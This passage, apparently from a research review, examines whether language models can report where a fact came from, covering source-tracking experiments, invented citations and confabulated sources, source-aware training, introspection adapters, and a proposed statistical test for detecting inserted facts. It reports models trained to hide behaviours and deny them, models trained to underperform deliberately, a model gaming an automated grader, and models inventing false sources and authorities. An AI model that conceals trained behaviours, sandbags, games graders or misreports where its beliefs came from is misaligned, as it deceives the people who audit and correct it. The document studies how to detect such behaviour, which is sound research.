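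Here $\bar{V}$ is the averaged value vector at one layer, and $\alpha$ sets how far to shift the values of a new run. Adding $d$ makes the cached state more like that of a run with a supporting document, and subtracting $d$ makes it less like that. The researchers fitted $d$ on some relations, such as capitals, and tested it on others, such as painters. With $\alpha$ at 3, the shift reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports, while random directions of the same length reversed at most 1.1 percent.

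They then repeated the full transplant but restored the recipient's original components along the fitted directions, in both keys and values. This changed 1.1 percent of reports in OLMo and none in Qwen. Transferring only the components along those directions changed 97.9 percent of reports in OLMo and 100 percent in Qwen.

The same directions also affect which source the model uses. When the researchers subtracted $d$ while the model read the question and answered, 71 percent of OLMo's answers and 51 percent of Qwen's switched from the document's value to the remembered one, despite instructions to use the document. The report thus depends on a state that also influences which source the model uses. This is good evidence of what Lindsey calls grounding, because changing the internal state changes the report.

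However, the reports on unaltered dialogues would not by themselves show introspection, because the document is visible and anyone who read the dialogue could have given the same reports. Only the edits to the cache show that the models produce these reports by some means other than rereading.

### What "context" and "knowledge" leave out

The perfect scores show what controls a report but don't measure how often reports are right. Afendulev and colleagues used a single wording of the source question and kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report before any intervention. For most models and documents, 92 to 100 percent of runs met this condition.

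It is also unclear what the models are reporting. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" would have given the same answer without the document, so it may have recalled the answer even though "context" counts as the expected report. The cached state might record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. Afendulev and colleagues also tried keeping the document fixed and varying the instructions, but this didn't settle the question.

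"Knowledge" here covers everything in the weights, including facts inserted by editing. If a model edited with ROME places the Space Needle in Paris with no document in its prompt, it should report "knowledge", and that report would be correct. An unedited model that says "Seattle" should give the same report. The experiment shows that a model can keep track of whether an answer came from its weights or its prompt, but it provides no evidence about whether a model can tell inserted facts from learned ones, since both come from the weights.

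Researchers can also distinguish answers based on the prompt from answers based on memory without asking the model about its sources. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, and then asked about the same fact. A linear classifier used the activations to predict whether the answer would follow the statement or the model's memory. It was right up to 87 percent of the time on kinds of relation it hadn't been trained on, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The classifier could do as well on a model that couldn't answer questions about its sources.

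### Invented support

A user might ask a model to support a fact instead of asking where it came from. Models can offer a lot of support, some of it made up. The clearest examples are in transcripts that Sutradhar and Roger published. The researchers had trained the models to treat the contents of a tag in the system prompt as their own knowledge, and they put the false fact in that tag rather than in the weights.

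In one transcript, the tag stated that the "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem" of 1929 requires central banks to raise interest rates during deflation. When the user asked for podcast talking points, Llama 3.1 8B added several claims that were not in the tag. It credited the theorem to the economist Gustav Cassel, working independently of Wicksell and Haberler, and said that the "First BIS Handbook of Monetary Policy" had codified it in 1931 and that American experience in 1937 had confirmed it. In another transcript, an OLMo model received a false claim about a "Steinmann thermal compression effect" beneath the Earth's crust. The model added that a Hermann Steinmann had proposed the effect in 1909 and that a research programme had confirmed it between 1996 and 2006.

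Models also invented explanations for contrary evidence. In one case, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history page gives the place and year as Cupertino and 1976, the OLMo model replied that the confusion came from a rebranding of the Cupertino office in 2006.

Some of the invented material concerned the fact's origin. With the claim about Apple in its system prompt, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995". This is a false source report, because the model had just read the claim in its prompt. The training could have produced it. The training documents relied on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag, and some of the prompts used to generate them called for supporting detail. An editing step then removed hedges and any allusion to the true fact. A model that learns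 to write such documents learns to write confident support for whatever the tag contains. Sutradhar and Roger drew the transcripts at random from responses that used the fact without citing the prompt, so we can tell from the examples that this happens, but we can't estimate how often.

Made-up authorities are harder to interpret after ordinary SDF, because the documents often contain them already. The finetuned model that cited Dr Elena Marconi's work on Fibonacci numbers and share prices took her from its universe context. She doesn't exist, but the model was repeating its training documents. An evaluator would have to search those documents for a name to find out whether the model had recalled it or made it up as a plausible addition to the claim. The distinction matters because only a recalled name is a clue to where the belief came from.

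Models also invent causes for visible tampering. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. The benchmark ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open-weight models. In every model, the words after a swap became less predictable to the model, so the swap had a measurable internal effect. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46 percent of replies, depending on the model, according to a jury of three language models. In fewer than 0.1 percent of replies, they said that a word had been substituted. When they discussed the odd word, they typically attributed it to a typo, a mistake in the user's question or a joke of their own. After a swap produced "There are 7 days in a week. Rowboat", one model apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

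It was reasonable to guess that the odd words were typos, since nobody had told the models about any tampering and typos are far more common. The swaps also continued while the models commented on them, which made the cause hard to state. Even so, the models attributed the odd words to themselves or the user when neither was responsible. An edited fact gives a model less evidence of tampering, because the text around it can be fluent.

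### Training a model to cite its documents

If ordinary training doesn't record sources, developers could change the training. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and taught a model to produce the right one after its answers.

The training data consisted of 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four fictitious people. Each document had an identifier made up of the first three letters of each person's surname, in random order. For example, a document about people named Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". When asked where Lora Johnston works, the model should name her employer and then give this identifier. The first training stage used all the documents with their identifiers. The second stage taught the model to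 answer questions and cite identifiers for only some of the documents, and the test used the rest.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that this training can produce faithful citations with little harm to the model's general ability to predict text, but the results depended heavily on the details. When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of each document, the model learned to produce it from the full text but not when answering questions about single facts, so they also tried having the model write out the rest of the document before citing it. Training on copies of each document with the sentences reordered was important too. They also had to stop the model from attending across documents packed into the same training sequence, because it otherwise associated identifiers with the wrong facts.

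The citation is the model's own report, since no other system looks anything up. But the identifier is a second fact the model learned to attach to the first, not a memory of learning it. The model could guess "joh" from the question, but not the other names. Each fact also appeared in only one document, whereas a common fact in real training data appears in thousands.

An editor could easily deceive such a system. In SDF, the editor could put a trusted encyclopedia's identifier on every synthetic document, and the model would learn to cite it. A mechanistic edit supplies no identifier, so the model might keep citing the document that states the old answer. In either case, a user with access to the real documents could look up the citation and find that it doesn't support the claim, without relying on the model's knowledge of where it learned the fact.

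### Training a model to describe its finetuning

Other researchers ask models what finetuning changed in them, without asking for a source document. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models finetuned to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour without any training in how to report it. The researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), describe it as real but unreliable.

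Self-reports seem to fail for newly learned facts in at least one setting. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel and colleagues finetuned small models on sets of 100 news stories. All the stories in a set described one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, but none contained the headline used to generate them. When the researchers asked "What news headline have you been trained on?", the models' answers scored an average of 1.00 on a five-point scale. Yet the models had learned about the event, since they wrote stories about it on request.

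Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make such models answer correctly. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this kind of training in general terms. With a single question per model, it comes to

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \tau_i, \qquad \min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\left(\theta_i \oplus A_{\phi},\, q_i,\, y_i\right)$$

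The original weights are $\theta_0$, and $\tau_i$ is the change that finetuning made in model $i$. The adapter $A_{\phi}$ is the same for all $N$ models, and $\oplus$ means adding it to a model's weights. Training adjusts the adapter until each model, when asked question $q_i$, gives the correct description $y_i$ of its own change. The researchers then apply the adapter to a finetuned model that was not used to train it.

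After training on 8,760 finetuned models, the adapter raised the average score on 100 new ones to 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. Of these results, this comes closest to a model reporting an inserted fact. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics, which scored 4.76 on its own task in Qwen, scored only 1.25 on headlines. The adapters seem to have learned to translate one kind of weight change into one kind of sentence. Every model in the headline test had been trained on some event, so the test didn't measure what a model with no inserted event would output.

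Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B and to eight groups of behaviours, from harmless quirks to sabotage. They added a second training stage that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. A partly overlapping group of researchers had instilled these behaviours, half of them through synthetic documents, and trained the models to deny them. An investigating agent with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. The agent made ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

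False alarms are the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them. Shenoy and colleagues also examined two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to hide their abilities. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of these models' responses described some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8 percent of responses from comparable models without that behaviour.

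A correct description also doesn't show that the behaviour is new. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter from a model that already had the behaviour. The adapter still made the model mention it 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 26 percent when finetuning had added the behaviour afterwards. The descriptions also don't reliably identify the cause of a behaviour. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader reported 16 of 52 such habits, but never reported that it was trying to please the grader.

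It is unclear whether the adapter produces the model's own report or a reading by an outside instrument. The edited weights help generate every word, so the adapter is more than an external classifier. But the model reports the change only with the adapter, which researchers trained on thousands of correct answers. Shenoy and colleagues believe that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has, because a very small adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance. This result shows that the information is easy to access but, as with a linear probe, it doesn't show that the unaided model uses it. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapters necessarily achieve introspection in the strict sense. The same doubt applies to the model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained to report the training stage in which a name appeared.

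### A test for inserted facts

None of these studies compares an edited model's answers about whether someone inserted a particular fact with its answers after sham edits. The test described here is a proposal, and its percentages are illustrative unless a source is given.

The researcher would ask the same question about every fact: did the model acquire it in its original training, or did someone add it later? The order of the two options should vary, and only the first word of the answer should count, so that the model can't reason from its own explanation. The prompt shouldn't warn that the model was just finetuned on something false, since that invites suspicion of anything odd. The facts would fall into these groups:

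| Facts | Treatment | What an answer of "added later" would show |
|---|---|---|
| False, inserted | ROME or SDF | Detection, or doubt about a strange claim |
| True, inserted | The same method, with a fact the model didn't know | Detection that doubt can't explain |
| Learned, both true facts and popular myths | None | A false alarm |
| Sham-edited | The same procedure, without the claim | A false alarm caused by the procedure |

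As a sham edit for SDF, a researcher could finetune the model on 40,000 documents about bakery ovens that never give a temperature, then ask the question about cakes. For ROME, the researcher could edit a fact about an unrelated landmark, then ask about the Space Needle. In both cases, the model has gone through the procedure, but the claim in question hasn't changed.

Unless a test includes both true inserted facts and learned falsehoods, a model that responds to falsity can seem to detect insertion. Suppose a model answers "added later" for 70 percent of falsehoods and 40 percent of truths, whether they were inserted or learned. If all the inserted facts are false and all the learned ones true, it will give that answer more often for inserted facts, but if half of each group is true, it will do so for 55 percent of both groups.

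The groups also need to match in familiarity. A model might answer "added later" for any subject that was rare in its training data, or for any answer to which it assigns an unusually high probability. Each inserted fact should therefore be paired with a learned fact that has a similar subject, number of mentions in training and answer probability. Researchers could count the mentions for models with a recorded pretraining history, such as those of Gottesman and colleagues.

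An outside predictor would show how well inserted facts can be identified from the text alone. It would see the claim and the edited model's other answers about the subject, but not that model's weights, activations or answer about the fact's origin. One predictor should be an unedited copy of the model, which would recognise many inserted falsehoods because it still holds the old answer. A more capable model could be a second. The edited model's answers about origin would show access to its own history only if they helped identify inserted facts even after accounting for the predictors' guesses.

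### Scoring the answers

A standard measure for such a test is $d'$, from signal detection theory. It separates the ability to tell two groups apart from a general tendency to say "yes":

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The hit rate $H$ is the share of inserted facts that the model labels "added later", and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of other facts that it labels this way. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. A model that labels both groups "added later" at the same rate scores zero, however high that rate is.

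If the model answers "added later" for 60 percent of edited facts and 45 percent of learned ones, then

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.45) = 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38$$

Although the model recognised 60 percent of the edits, this score reflects weak discrimination between edited and learned facts. Under the usual assumptions, a model with this score would pick the edited fact from a pair of one edited and one learned fact about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The researcher would need about 170 facts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small difference. The rates that Shenoy and colleagues report for hidden underperformance, 33.0 and 15.8 percent, correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.56.

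Even a $d'$ of 0.38 might owe little to the model's access to its own history. If a predictor given only the text classified 58 percent of the edited facts and 44 percent of the learned ones as "added later", its $d'$ would be 0.35, almost as high as the model's.

The false alarm rate also has to come from the edited model. Editing might make a model more likely to answer "added later" about any fact, so that it gives this answer 60 percent of the time for edited and learned facts alike. Comparing that rate with 45 percent in an unedited copy would again give 0.38, even though the edited model's answers wouldn't distinguish edited facts from learned ones.

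### When edits are rare

A model could do much better than this and still be of little use for finding edits. Suppose it answers "added later" for 80 percent of edited facts and 20 percent of unedited ones, a $d'$ of about 1.7, and that one fact in 1,000 is an edit. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a flagged fact is an edit is

$$P(\text{edited}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.999} \approx 0.004$$

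or 0.4 percent. Among 100,000 facts, the model would flag 80 of the 100 edits along with 19,980 facts that nobody had touched. For a flagged fact to be as likely as not an edit, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20 percent to 0.08 percent, or about one unedited fact in 1,250.

Asking the model again wouldn't help much if it makes the same mistake about the same fact each time, but a different method could. If the errors of the best classifier that Youssef and colleagues built for ROME edits were independent of the model's, a fact flagged by both would have about a 22 percent chance of being an edit. The errors may well be related, though, since an unusually confident answer could lead both to wrongly flag the same fact.

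The same self-reports would be more useful to someone who already had reason to suspect an edit. If other evidence put the probability that someone had edited a particular fact at 50 percent, an answer of "added later" from this model would raise it to 80 percent, and the opposite answer would lower it to 20 percent.
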